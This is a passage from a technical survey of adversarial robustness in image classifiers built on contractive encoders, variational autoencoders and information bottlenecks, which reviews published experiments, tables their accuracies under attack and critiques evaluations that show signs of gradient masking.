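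The main results for neural networks each use a single value of $\lambda$. Jakubovitz and Giryes chose 0.1 for MNIST, which lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points, and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, where it rose by 0.4 points. Hoffman and colleagues chose 0.01 by looking at both clean accuracy and robustness to random noise. These values are not directly comparable, because Jakubovitz and Giryes multiply $\lambda$ by an unsquared norm and Hoffman and colleagues multiply it by half the mean squared norm. On MNIST, adding the penalty only after ordinary training gave slightly higher clean accuracy and a slightly larger distance than using it from the start.

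### Frozen contractive encoders

None of these experiments tests a contractive encoder as a front end in the strict sense, where the encoder is trained without labels and then frozen, and a separate classifier takes its code as input. There appears to be no published test of such a system under an informed attack.

Rifai and colleagues' technical report describes a CIFAR-10 system that would suit a test of noise robustness. It whitens small image patches with PCA, encodes them with a contractive encoder of 50 to 400 units, sums the codes over each quarter of the image and passes the resulting 200 to 1,600 features to a linear classifier. But the report has placeholders where the accuracies should be and describes no test on perturbed images.

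The missing test matters because an autoencoder's stability need not carry over to the classifier. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (2025) proves this for reconstruction by constructing a case where an autoencoder rebuilds clean images perfectly and attacked images almost perfectly, yet the classifier that follows does well on clean images and poorly under attack.

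*FUNN* (Vigouroux and Picard, 2018) comes closest to the missing experiment. Vigouroux and Picard froze the encoder of a plain convolutional autoencoder, trained a small classifier on its MNIST codes to about 97% accuracy, and attacked the encoder and classifier together. L2 DeepFool fooled the system on 94% of images, with an average perturbation of length 1.25. When they trained the encoder against a second network that generated perturbations, L-infinity DeepFool succeeded on 4% of images after 50 steps and 89% after 200.

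## KL weighting in trained classifiers

Raising the KL weight can make a VAE's reconstructions harder to corrupt, as the margin derived by Camuto and colleagues suggests. That margin is weak evidence about a classifier that takes the centre of the code as input, and experiments on classifiers have produced conflicting results.

### The variational information bottleneck

The best-known experiment has no image decoder at all. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, build on the information bottleneck, an older principle that a code should hold as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the image. Both quantities are hard to compute for images, so they minimise a bound instead:

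$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\ln q(y_n\mid z)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid x_n),\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big]\Big).$$

Here $p(z\mid x_n)$ is the encoder's normal distribution for image $x_n$, and $q(y_n\mid z)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label given a sampled code $z$. The KL term is the same as in a VAE, and its average is an upper bound on the information the code carries about the image. The classification loss replaces the reconstruction error, so the encoder learns from the labels.

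This replacement changes how much a given value of $\beta$ matters. Guessing evenly among ten digits gives a classification loss of only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats per image (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while a VAE's reconstruction loss can reach hundreds of nats. Setting $\beta = 0.01$ therefore gives the KL term substantial weight here, although the same value would be negligible in most VAEs.

With a 256-number code on MNIST, the test error was 1.13% at $\beta = 0.001$, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The error rose steeply once $\beta$ passed about 0.01, where the code held less than 3.3 bits, too few to tell ten digits apart. The best results came from codes holding roughly 10 to 100 bits.

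Alemi and colleagues then attacked the networks, averaging the predictions over 12 sampled codes. The one-step attack cut the ordinary network's accuracy to about 5% at an L-infinity limit of 0.35 and about 1% at 0.5. Bottleneck networks did better, and their advantage grew with $\beta$. Carlini and Wagner's iterated L2 attack cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 0%, but bottleneck networks kept a significant share of theirs over a broad range of $\beta$.

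Two results suggest that the attack was not working well. For larger $\beta$, it often found no adversarial image within its allotted iterations, although an attack with no limit on the perturbation's size should always succeed. The networks also looked surprisingly robust at $\beta = 10^{-11}$, where the KL term has practically no effect, so this robustness cannot come from compression. Alemi and colleagues attribute it to the classifier being approximately quadratic.

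For ImageNet, they whitened the 1,536 features that a pretrained network computes from each photograph and trained a bottleneck of 1,024 numbers on them. Accuracy was 80.12% at $\beta = 0.01$, 78.87% at $\beta = 0$ and 80.4% for the original network. They then tried to make each network label 30 photographs as soccer balls.

| Network | Attack reached the target class | Average L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
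| Original | 100% | 14.4 |
| Whitened features, no bottleneck | 100% | 6.5 |
| Whitened features, bottleneck | 57% | 43.3 |

The attack needed a perturbation three times as long for the bottleneck network as for the original network. The larger factor of 6.7 comes from comparing the bottleneck network with the other whitened network, which was more fragile than the original, as one would expect if whitening magnifies weak directions. The attack also changed the predicted class of all 30 photographs, including the 13 that it failed to get classified as soccer balls, so accuracy under attack was zero in all three cases.

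### Stronger attacks on the bottleneck

Later work on bottlenecks reported even better results, including more robustness than adversarial training with no loss of clean accuracy. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) retrained such networks for *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* and found signs of gradient masking.

On MNIST, they reproduced the large gains under the one-step attack. But some networks stayed above 10% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing, so the attack must have missed some inputs that the networks misclassify. They then ran 40 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.2 on networks with $\beta = 0.01$, with restarts from random points. With enough restarts, accuracy fell to zero. At a limit of 0.1, the same procedure could make bottleneck networks less accurate than the ordinary network.

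For CIFAR-10, they also used a variant that compares each code with a normal distribution centred on a point for its class, rather than with a single standard normal. A 20-step attack with one start was so unreliable that some ordinary networks appeared more robust than an adversarially trained one. Against a combination of stronger attacks with a limit of 8/255, ordinary networks scored 0%. The best bottleneck network scored 15.8%, with clean accuracy above 90%, but the results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

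Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether a bottleneck adds any robustness. The 15.8% could reflect a small real gain or an imperfect attack. Plots of the loss around attacked images showed large flat regions, where gradients give an attack little guidance. These regions are a more likely cause of the masking than the random codes alone.

Recent papers still build on the earlier claims. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) adapts the method to mislabelled training data and argues that its objective inherits the variational bottleneck's robustness to attacks. The re-test makes this a weak premise. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) takes adversarial training as the strongest baseline and tries to lose less clean accuracy.

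*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) investigates whether a discrete code protects a classifier of radio signals better than a continuous one. Its encoder replaces each code with the nearest entry in a learned list. This step is a form of rounding, so tests of such a system need the same checks for gradient masking.

### What an ideal bottleneck would keep

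Even a perfectly trained bottleneck may not be robust, because it limits information rather than distance in pixel space. In the exact solution of the information bottleneck, the code depends on the image only through the probability of each class given that image. In the earlier example with two directions, these probabilities depend only on the score $2x_1 + 20x_2$, the fragile rule whose accuracy fell to 49.4% under attack.

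Raising the KL weight $\beta$ in a bottleneck adds noise to the code but does not change which score the code encodes. Until the code collapses, a classifier that averages over the noise makes the same decisions as the fragile rule. A linear VAE, however, has to reconstruct pixels, so it drops the low-variance direction first. The same KL weight can therefore remove a fragile direction from a VAE's code but leave it in the code of a bottleneck.

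Training may also miss the ideal solution. Korshunova and colleagues built a problem with two inputs. The sign of the first always gives the correct class, and flipping it typically takes a large change. The second lies between $-1$ and 1, and its sign gives the correct class 90% of the time. A classifier needs only one bit, the sign of the first input, but a trained bottleneck also used the second, and shifting that input by 1 was an effective attack.

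### Setting the capacity directly

Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack*, trained an encoder, an image decoder and a classifier together. The code had 100 numbers and the classifier two hidden layers of 64 units. Their objective adds the classification loss to the reconstruction loss and replaces the usual KL term with

$$\beta\,\big|\mathrm{KL}[q(z\mid x),\,\mathcal N(0,I)]-C\big|.$$

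The weight $\beta$ stays very high, typically around 1,000, to hold the KL divergence near a target $C$. The experiment varied $C$, which sets how much information the code may carry, so it does not directly test the effect of raising $\beta$ alone.

They attacked the classifier with 40 steps of PGD, using L-infinity limits of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, and found no consistent link between $C$ and accuracy under attack. On Fashion-MNIST, targets of 0.01 and 1 helped against small perturbations, but 0.01 also lowered clean accuracy.

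They then fixed $C$ at its best value for each dataset and added a penalty on the absolute size of the classifier's weights, hoping the classifier would ignore the less useful coordinates. With $C=1$ on MNIST, the best of four penalty strengths gave 94.0% accuracy on clean digits and 13.6% at a limit of 0.075. With $C=10$ on Fashion-MNIST, the weakest penalty gave 76.4% on clean images and 21.6% at 0.025. The penalty did not seem to improve robustness, and the clean accuracies are low for these datasets.

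The MNIST figure is also hard to reconcile with the stated capacity. A KL divergence of 1 nat allows a single sampled code to carry at most 1 nat about the digit, and Fano's inequality, which relates information to the lowest possible error rate, then limits accuracy to about 69%. An accuracy of 94% is possible only if the classifier used the centre of the code or several samples, or if the KL term was scaled differently, such as by averaging over coordinates. The nominal values of $C$ may therefore overstate how strongly the system compressed the images.

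When Maggipinto and colleagues decoded the code of an attacked digit, the reconstructed image usually resembled the wrong class that the classifier had chosen. For example, the reconstruction of a 0 misclassified as a 6 looked like a 6. This shows that the perturbation had moved the code into another digit's region, so a better classifier on the same code would probably have made the same mistake.

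Attacks could often be detected from their larger reconstruction error. In the experiments with the extra penalty, a simple detector was right about 95% to 99% of the time on MNIST and 63% to 85% on Fashion-MNIST. The attack was not designed to keep the reconstruction error low, so these figures apply only to an attacker who ignores the detector.

### Codes that move less

Measurements of the code itself are more favourable to a large KL weight. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, trained VAEs with 128-number codes on Fashion-MNIST, with $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10. They searched for perturbations of length at most 1 that moved an image's code as far as possible or brought it close to the code of a chosen target image.

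As $\beta$ rose, the codes of attacked images stayed closer to those of the original images, but the attacks still worked. Even at large $\beta$, the reconstruction of an attacked image resembled the target more than the original, and the perturbations were no more visible than at smaller $\beta$.

The codes of different images were probably also moving closer together. Between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, the average KL term fell from 15.1 to 3.9 nats, so the codes held much less information for telling images apart. A more useful measure would divide how far an attacked code moves by its distance to the next class.

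Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, made a finer comparison, with 50 values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They combined the Jacobians of the code's centre $c$ and spread $\sigma$ into a single matrix,

$$G(x)=J_c^\top J_c+J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma.$$

For a small perturbation $\delta$, $\delta^\top G\delta$ approximates the expected squared movement of the code. The most damaging direction is the eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue, so an attacker can compute it without an iterative search. As $\beta$ rose, the largest eigenvalue fell and a larger perturbation was needed to spoil the reconstruction.

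This result supports the theory that a larger KL weight shrinks the encoder's response, at least on these datasets. It is less clear whether a larger weight also shrinks every direction more evenly. Khan and Storkey measure evenness by $-\sum_k\lambda_k\ln\lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues, and treat a low value as a sign of evenness. However, if the eigenvalues are scaled to add up to 1, this quantity is highest when they are equal. Without that scaling, it can fall simply because all the eigenvalues shrink.

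They also tested mixup, an alternative to raising $\beta$ that trains the VAE to encode a blend of two images as the matching blend of their codes. Mixup lowered the largest eigenvalue with less damage to the reconstructions than raising $\beta$ did. Neither experiment included a classifier.

### Penalising dependence between coordinates

A large KL weight removes information as well as smoothing the code. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, tried to avoid this by penalising only one part of the KL term. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes pooled over all training images. The average KL term is then

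$$I(x;z)+\mathrm{KL}\Big[q(z),\prod_j q(z_j)\Big]+\sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_j),p(z_j)\big].$$

The first part of the KL term is the information that the code carries about the image. The second, called total correlation, measures how strongly the coordinates depend on one another, and the third measures how far each coordinate is from a standard normal distribution. Willetts and colleagues raised the weight only on total correlation. On CelebA, this increased the encoder's spread more and damaged the model less than raising the weight on the whole KL term.

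The extra weight would have no effect in a linear VAE trained on normally distributed data. The best code at $\beta=1$ consists of principal components, which are independent for such data, so total correlation is already zero. Any benefit for real images has to come from nonlinear structure.

They also developed a hierarchical version, Seatbelt-VAE, with several layers of codes. The decoder reads all of them, so an attacker cannot control the reconstruction through the lowest layer alone. To test classification, they trained small networks on the codes and then attacked the encoder. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

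| Dataset | Encoder | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Ordinary VAE | 72% | 15% |
| SVHN | Total-correlation penalty | 69% | 46% |
| SVHN | Hierarchical, with penalty | 78% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary VAE | 57% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total-correlation penalty | 49% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hierarchical, with penalty | 48% | 39% |

On SVHN, the hierarchical model improved accuracy both on clean images and under attack. On CIFAR-10, it gained 23 points under attack but lost nine on clean images. But the attack did not use the classifier's gradient. It minimised the sum of the perturbation's length and the divergence between the perturbed image's code and the code of a target image from another class. An attacker who wants only a wrong label can cross the nearest class boundary without reaching the target's code.

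The perturbations may also have differed in size. The attack penalizes a perturbation's length instead of limiting it, so when an encoder's output is hard to change, the search may end with a small perturbation. Willetts and colleagues describe this happening with the hierarchical model on face images. The last column may therefore compare a large perturbation of one system with a small perturbation of another, and a fixed limit would be fairer.

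Kuzina and colleagues successfully attacked a different hierarchical model, NVAE, by targeting only its higher layers. When they attacked the fewest layers, the reconstructions of attacked faces were about twice as similar to the target as to the original. This shows that a hierarchy alone offers limited protection, but it does not refute the result for Seatbelt-VAE, which has an extra penalty on total correlation that NVAE lacks.

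### Why a VAE fails to re-encode its own images

*The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a VAE decodes a code $z$ into an image and encodes that image again, the result may not be close to $z$. After several rounds of encoding and decoding, a coloured digit can drift into a different image.

The ordinary VAE objective evaluates the encoder only on training images. Even a perfect solution leaves the encoder's output undetermined on all other images, including those the decoder produces. Raising the KL weight $\beta$ changes the penalty on the training images, but the encoder is still not evaluated on any others. An attacked image is also outside the training set, so the encoder may respond to it just as arbitrarily.

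Cemgil and colleagues add a second pass to the training. The encoder turns a training image into a code $z$, the decoder produces an image $\tilde x$ from it, and the encoder turns $\tilde x$ into a second code $z'$. The objective then includes the penalty

$$\frac{\|z'-\rho z\|_2^2}{2(1-\rho^2)},$$

together with a term that keeps the spread of $z'$ from shrinking to nothing. With their choice of $\rho = 0.975$, the penalty is about ten times the squared distance. The decoder does not adapt to this penalty, and the usual KL term still sets the scale of the codes, so the encoder cannot satisfy it just by making every code smaller.

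They trained the encoder without labels or attacks, froze it, and then trained a linear classifier on the centre of its 64-number code. They mainly compared their method with the smooth encoder, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. The smooth encoder also trains on a second image, but finds that image by attacking the encoder. The table gives digit-recognition accuracy on ColorMNIST, a coloured version of MNIST, under informed PGD attacks with two L-infinity limits.

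| Encoder | Clean | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Smooth, trained at 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 4 |
| Smooth, trained at 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 4 |
| Self-consistent | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1.5 |
| Self-consistent, added afterwards | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 1.5 |

The self-consistent encoder raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and accuracy at a limit of 0.1 by 82 points. The smooth encoder trained at 0.1 failed almost completely at 0.2, while the self-consistent one, which was not trained for a particular perturbation size, declined more gradually. In the last row, Cemgil and colleagues retrained a finished VAE using only images from its own decoder. This raised accuracy at 0.1 from 5.8% to 72.8%, so much of the ordinary VAE's weakness came from how its encoder behaved away from the training images.

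However, self-consistency is not sufficient for robustness. PCA is exactly self-consistent, since projecting a rebuilt image returns the same code, but informed attacks still fool classifiers that use PCA codes. The added term helps by correcting nonlinear encoders, which, unlike PCA, can return a different code for a rebuilt image.

On CelebA, the results depend heavily on the attribute. The table compares the self-consistent encoder with a smooth encoder trained with 20 attack steps. The second column gives the approximate accuracy of giving every face the same answer.

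| Attribute | Same answer for all | Self-consistent, clean | Self-consistent, 0.1 | Smooth, clean | Smooth, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 98% | 97.9% | 85.2% | 97.4% | 86.5% |
| Mustache | 96% | 96.1% | 91.5% | 95.7% | 84.4% |
| Necklace | 87% | 86.1% | 78.4% | 88.0% | 78.9% |
| Eyeglasses | 94% | 95.4% | 68.9% | 95.7% | 33.0% |
| Smiling | 50% | 77.7% | 3.6% | 85.7% | 1.1% |
| Lipstick | 50% | 81.0% | 7.3% | 80.3% | 0.6% |

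Accuracy under attack is high only for attributes that few faces have. For baldness, mustaches and necklaces, clean accuracy is barely better than always answering "no", and an attack can't change that answer. For smiling and lipstick, where the classes are balanced and the classifier has to use information from the code, accuracy under attack falls below 8%. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 is large for photographs, so the classifier may still have some robustness to smaller perturbations. The ColorMNIST result is much stronger evidence than the CelebA averages would be.

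Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, correct the code after encoding instead of retraining the encoder. Starting from the encoder's output, they take random steps towards codes from which the decoder is likely to produce the given image. They prove that, for very small perturbations, the exact distributions of plausible codes for the clean and attacked images are nearly the same. Enough steps should therefore undo much of the attack.

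They report large improvements over earlier defences, which transferred poorly between datasets. However, their attacker has access to the encoder and classifier but not the correction step, so the test does not cover a fully informed attack. Their accuracy measure also counts every prediction the attack fails to change, including those that were already wrong.

### Training against the largest change in the code

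Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, use a KL divergence for a different purpose, which is to limit how much a perturbation changes an image's code distribution. For each training image $x$, they search for the perturbed image $x'$ whose code distribution differs most from the original's, and then penalise $\mathrm{KL}[p(z\mid x),p(z\mid x')]$. The search needs no labels, so one encoder can serve several classifiers.

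Unlike the contractive penalty, the KL penalty does not fall when the encoder merely scales down its codes. The KL divergence measures the distance between codes relative to their spread, so halving both the centres and the spreads leaves it unchanged.

They prove that the average loss under attack is at most the average clean training loss plus

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid x),p(z\mid x')\big]},$$

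where $M$ is the largest loss the classifier can have on any code. The guarantee applies to any classifier trained on the code but is loose. With $M=3$ and an average divergence of only 0.1, the second term is 0.67, nearly the loss of a classifier that gives the correct class a probability of one half.

On MNIST with an L-infinity limit of 0.1, Nguyen and colleagues' VAE reached 99.1% accuracy on clean digits and 98.0% under a PGD attack, compared with 99.0% and 98.5% for supervised adversarial training. They set the KL weight $\beta$ to zero in this experiment to make the comparison with a plain autoencoder fair. They generally recommend keeping the weight small because the KL term can limit what the code expresses, though they mention that a slight increase improved the result. The encoder's robustness therefore came from training on perturbed images, not from a large $\beta$.

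They considered VAEs poorly suited to learning features from photographs like those in CIFAR-10, so they used contrastive learning instead, which trains an encoder to give similar codes to altered copies of the same image. With the same kind of penalty, accuracy was 82.3% on clean images and 42.6% under perturbations of 8/255, compared with 91.3% and 0.6% without the penalty.

### Where the disagreements come from

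The next table collects results from attacks on the classifier's decision. All limits are L-infinity.

| System and data | Code size | KL weight | Labels train encoder | Limit | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, MNIST (Korshunova) | 256 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.2 | 98–99% | 0% |
| Class-based bottleneck, CIFAR-10 (Korshunova) | 256 | 0.14 | Yes | 8/255 | over 90% | 15.8% at best |
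| Joint classifier, MNIST (Maggipinto) | 100 | about 1,000, $C=1$ | Yes | 0.075 | 94.0% | 13.6% |
| Joint classifier, Fashion-MNIST (Maggipinto) | 100 | about 1,000, $C=10$ | Yes | 0.025 | 76.4% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary VAE, ColorMNIST (Cemgil) | 64 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 93.8% | 5.8% |
| Self-consistent VAE, ColorMNIST (Cemgil) | 64 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 97.3% | 88.1% |
| Worst-case code penalty, MNIST (Nguyen) | – | 0 | No | 0.1 | 99.1% | 98.0% |

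The rows differ in too many ways to support a ranking of the methods, but accuracy under attack does not increase with KL weight. The two systems that did well both trained the encoder on images outside the training set. One used images produced by the decoder, and the other used attacked images.

Studies that favour a large $\beta$ mostly test attacks on the code or the reconstruction. Such attacks are designed to move the code as far as possible, while attacks on the classifier are designed to reduce the margin as much as possible. The code can therefore move less under attack without any change in how much the margin can be reduced. This explains how Khan and Storkey could find steady improvement with $\beta$ while Maggipinto and colleagues found no pattern with capacity.

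Differences in how the studies handled sampling explain some of the remaining differences in their results. Alemi and colleagues saw no noticeable change when they replaced 12 sampled codes with the centre, but Korshunova and colleagues did. In one of their artificial problems, one input predicts the class correctly 95% of the time and 100 others are each only weakly related to the class. On this problem, the bottleneck was more robust than a linear classifier only when it used sampled codes. Cemgil and colleagues used the centre, so neither noisy gradients nor a vote over samples can explain their result.

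Labels also affect robustness, but leaving them out is not enough to make an encoder robust. Training with labels rewards keeping any feature that predicts the class, even one that a tiny perturbation can reverse, whereas training for reconstruction favours features that change many pixels. The ordinary VAE on ColorMNIST was trained without labels, yet an attack at 0.1 still reduced its accuracy to 5.8%.

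## Rebuilding the image through an autoencoder before classification

Some systems decode the compressed representation back into an image and give that image to an ordinary classifier. Meng and Chen (2017) give the usual argument for this in *MagNet*. If natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, attacked images probably lie off it. An autoencoder trained only on natural images can produce only images like them, so it should move a slightly attacked image back to a nearby point on the surface, where the classifier is reliable.

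### Two ways to fail

The argument assumes that the encoder still finds roughly the right code. With encoder $A$, decoder $B$ and classifier $f$, the prediction is $f(B(A(x)))$, so the decoder and classifier together are just another classifier that takes the code as input. As Maggipinto and colleagues' decoded digits showed, a perturbation can move the code into another digit's region, and the decoder then draws the wrong digit. By the chain rule, the gradient of a score with respect to the pixels is

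$$J_A^\top J_B^\top\,\nabla f,$$

and an informed attacker can compute this product as easily as the gradient of the classifier alone.

The other weakness is that the rebuilt images are blurry, while the classifier was trained on sharp ones. When the code does not determine a fine detail, a decoder trained on squared error minimizes its expected error by outputting the average of the possibilities. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues, 2024) reports that an autoencoder in front of an unchanged classifier of breast-tissue images lowered clean accuracy from 85.1% to 70.0%. An autoencoder placed after the convolutional layers, where it rebuilds features instead of pixels, lowered it only to 82.4%.

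MagNet lost much less accuracy, going from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. But it hardly compresses the images. The middle layer of its MNIST autoencoder holds about 588 numbers for 784 pixels, and its CIFAR-10 autoencoder has no narrow layer. A wider code gives sharper images but also lets more of a perturbation through.

### Attacks that ignore the autoencoder

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack reduced Meng and Chen's unprotected classifiers to 0% accuracy, while MagNet scored 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of the defense. MagNet also includes detectors that reject any input the autoencoder rebuilds badly, and these scores count rejected attack images as successes. MagNet could therefore score 99.9% on some attacked CIFAR-10 images, well above its accuracy on clean ones.

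Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, chained two autoencoders on MNIST. The first, a denoiser with a 64-number bottleneck, learned to reconstruct clean digits from attacked ones. The second compressed the cleaned digit to between 20 and 331 numbers, and a small fully connected network classified that code. The attacker used only one-step attacks, computed without accounting for either autoencoder, on either a network of the same design as the defender's or a larger one. The table gives accuracy averaged over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.5 in L-infinity norm or from 0 to 3.5 in L2 norm, using the best code size in each case.

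| Attacker's network, norm | No defence | Code only | Denoiser only | Denoiser, then code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, L-infinity | 13.8% | 51.1% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Larger, L-infinity | 18.5% | 48.6% | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Same design, L2 | 27.8% | 76.8% | 85.3% | 85.2% |
| Larger, L2 | 31.1% | 60.5% | 69.1% | 68.8% |

Compression alone helped a good deal, and codes of 40 to 80 numbers worked best. Adding compression to the denoiser gave at most 1.5 points of improvement and slightly worse results in L2.

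The denoiser's success is partly due to how it was trained. Sahay and colleagues trained it on perturbations computed against the same classifier design, with an L-infinity size of 0.25. Perturbations from the larger network did less harm to the undefended classifier but much more to the defended one, so the denoiser had probably learned a pattern specific to the first design's gradients. The attack was also weak, since accuracy averaged 96% over limits up to 0.5, and at 0.5 no classifier can do better than guess against a strong attack.

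### A variational autoencoder against JPEG

Luo and Pfister (2018), in *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, compared a VAE with JPEG to test whether learned compression defends a classifier better than ordinary compression. They trained the VAE only on clean images, lowered the KL weight to get sharper reconstructions, and used attacks designed without accounting for the defence. The latent codes had 256 dimensions for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR-10.

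On MNIST, with a one-step perturbation of 26% of the image's L2 norm, accuracy was 40.8% without a defence, 50.5% with JPEG at quality 23 and 84.5% with the VAE. On CIFAR-10, the VAE was only slightly ahead of JPEG, with 70.9% against 64.4% for a 1% perturbation and 23.3% against 20.1% for a 20% perturbation. The classifier's accuracy on clean images was 86.6%, so the 1% perturbation and the VAE's blur together lowered accuracy by almost 16 points.

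For 299-by-299-pixel photographs, Luo and Pfister cut each image into square patches, rebuilt each patch separately and reassembled the image, averaging the pixels where patches overlapped. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 photographs under the one-step attack. The undefended classifier scored 94.5% on clean images.

| Defence | Numbers kept per patch | Perturbation 1% | Perturbation 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
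| None | – | 35.0% | 25.3% |
| VAE, patches of 16 pixels | 512 of 768 | 80.2% | 47.0% |
| VAE, patches of 64 pixels | 1,024 of 12,288 | 76.2% | 56.3% |
| JPEG, quality 23 | – | 86.0% | 40.1% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | – | 76.8% | 54.8% |

For both methods, stronger compression works worse against small perturbations and better against large ones. The VAE with large patches and JPEG at quality 10 perform almost equally well, even though the comparison favours the VAE in two ways. Luo and Pfister smoothed the VAE's output with a filter that added roughly 10 points, apparently without doing the same for JPEG. They also trained the patch VAE on patches from the same 1,000 photographs used for testing. These results show no clear advantage of learned compression over JPEG.

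### Attacks through the autoencoder

Gu and Rigazio found in 2014 that a classifier behind an autoencoder was easier to fool than the classifier alone when the attacker took both into account. Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021), in *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, repeated the cascade experiment with informed attacks and added a version whose classifier takes the denoiser's bottleneck code as input. The codes had 81 numbers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 768 for CIFAR-10, a quarter of the image's 3,072. The table gives accuracy under PGD with an L2 limit of 0.25.

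| What the classifier receives | CIFAR-10 clean | Unaware | Informed | MNIST clean | Unaware | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 90.4% | – | 39.5% | 98.7% | – | 97.4% |
| Denoiser's rebuilt image | 88.6% | 85.9% | 57.0% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 53.5% |
| Code of the rebuilt image | 84.7% | 83.9% | 62.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 29.1% |
| Denoiser's own code | 83.3% | 82.2% | 55.3% | 96.6% | 96.5% | 16.3% |
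| Plain autoencoder's code | 84.7% | 83.7% | 57.3% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 91.9% |

In the unaware columns, the autoencoders appear to give almost complete protection, but in the informed columns they do not. On CIFAR-10 they still raise accuracy under attack by 16 to 23 points, while lowering accuracy on clean images by 2 to 7 points. On MNIST all four make the system more fragile. A perturbation of length 0.25 hardly affects the original classifier, but it cuts accuracy to 16.3% for the classifier that takes the denoiser's code as input. This may be because the denoiser has no nonlinear units before its output layer, so its code is a linear function of the pixels and may magnify weak directions, as whitening does. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same design raised accuracy under the informed attack on Fashion-MNIST from 55.9% to 70.3%.

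Two of the systems share an encoder and differ only in whether the classifier receives the rebuilt image or the code. Classifying the rebuilt image worked better on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with and without an attack, but worse on Fashion-MNIST, so neither arrangement is reliably more robust.

Mahfuz and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which does not limit the size of the perturbations. For the denoiser's code on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 82.8% when the attack was designed without the denoiser and 9.8% when it was designed with it. Accuracy was below 12% in every test where the attack took the defense into account, as one would expect of any classifier when perturbations can be any size. The length of the perturbations would be the useful measure, but the paper does not report it.

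### Which kind of autoencoder

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Defense Mechanisms based on AutoEncoder Reconstructions*, Hlihor, Volpi and Malagò compared plain and variational autoencoders, along with denoising and contractive versions of each. Every model had 128 latent dimensions and reconstructed the image before passing it to a convolutional classifier. They attacked the autoencoder and classifier together using the Carlini-Wagner method, with L-infinity limits ranging from 0.05 to 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and from 0.005 to 0.03 on Belgian traffic signs.

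Adding noise during training helped most. Autoencoders trained with stronger Gaussian noise, up to a standard deviation of 0.4, were more robust to the attack, and training them to remove the noise clearly improved robustness further in some cases. Adding the contractive penalty to the VAE helped slightly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the other cases, the penalty made no significant difference or lowered accuracy.

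Increasing the spread of the VAE's sampled codes at test time improved accuracy under large perturbations but lowered it on clean images. Hlihor and colleagues switched sampling off when they computed the attacks, to avoid noisy gradients. The attacks therefore targeted a slightly different system from the one tested, and an attack that averaged gradients over many samples might remove some of the gain.

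In the same study, attacks moved the codes of plain and variational autoencoders by similar distances, but the plain autoencoder's codes were spread about three times as widely, so the VAE's codes moved further relative to their spread. The plain autoencoder still had no clear advantage in accuracy.

### MagNet and Defense-GAN on re-evaluation

Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet would withstand an informed attack. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through one of their CIFAR-10 autoencoders, with the detectors removed, accuracy fell to 0%. They proposed training eight different autoencoders and picking one at random for each image, to keep the choice secret from the attacker. Accuracy on perturbations computed against one autoencoder stayed above 90% when the system used a different one, and above 80% when it chose at random.

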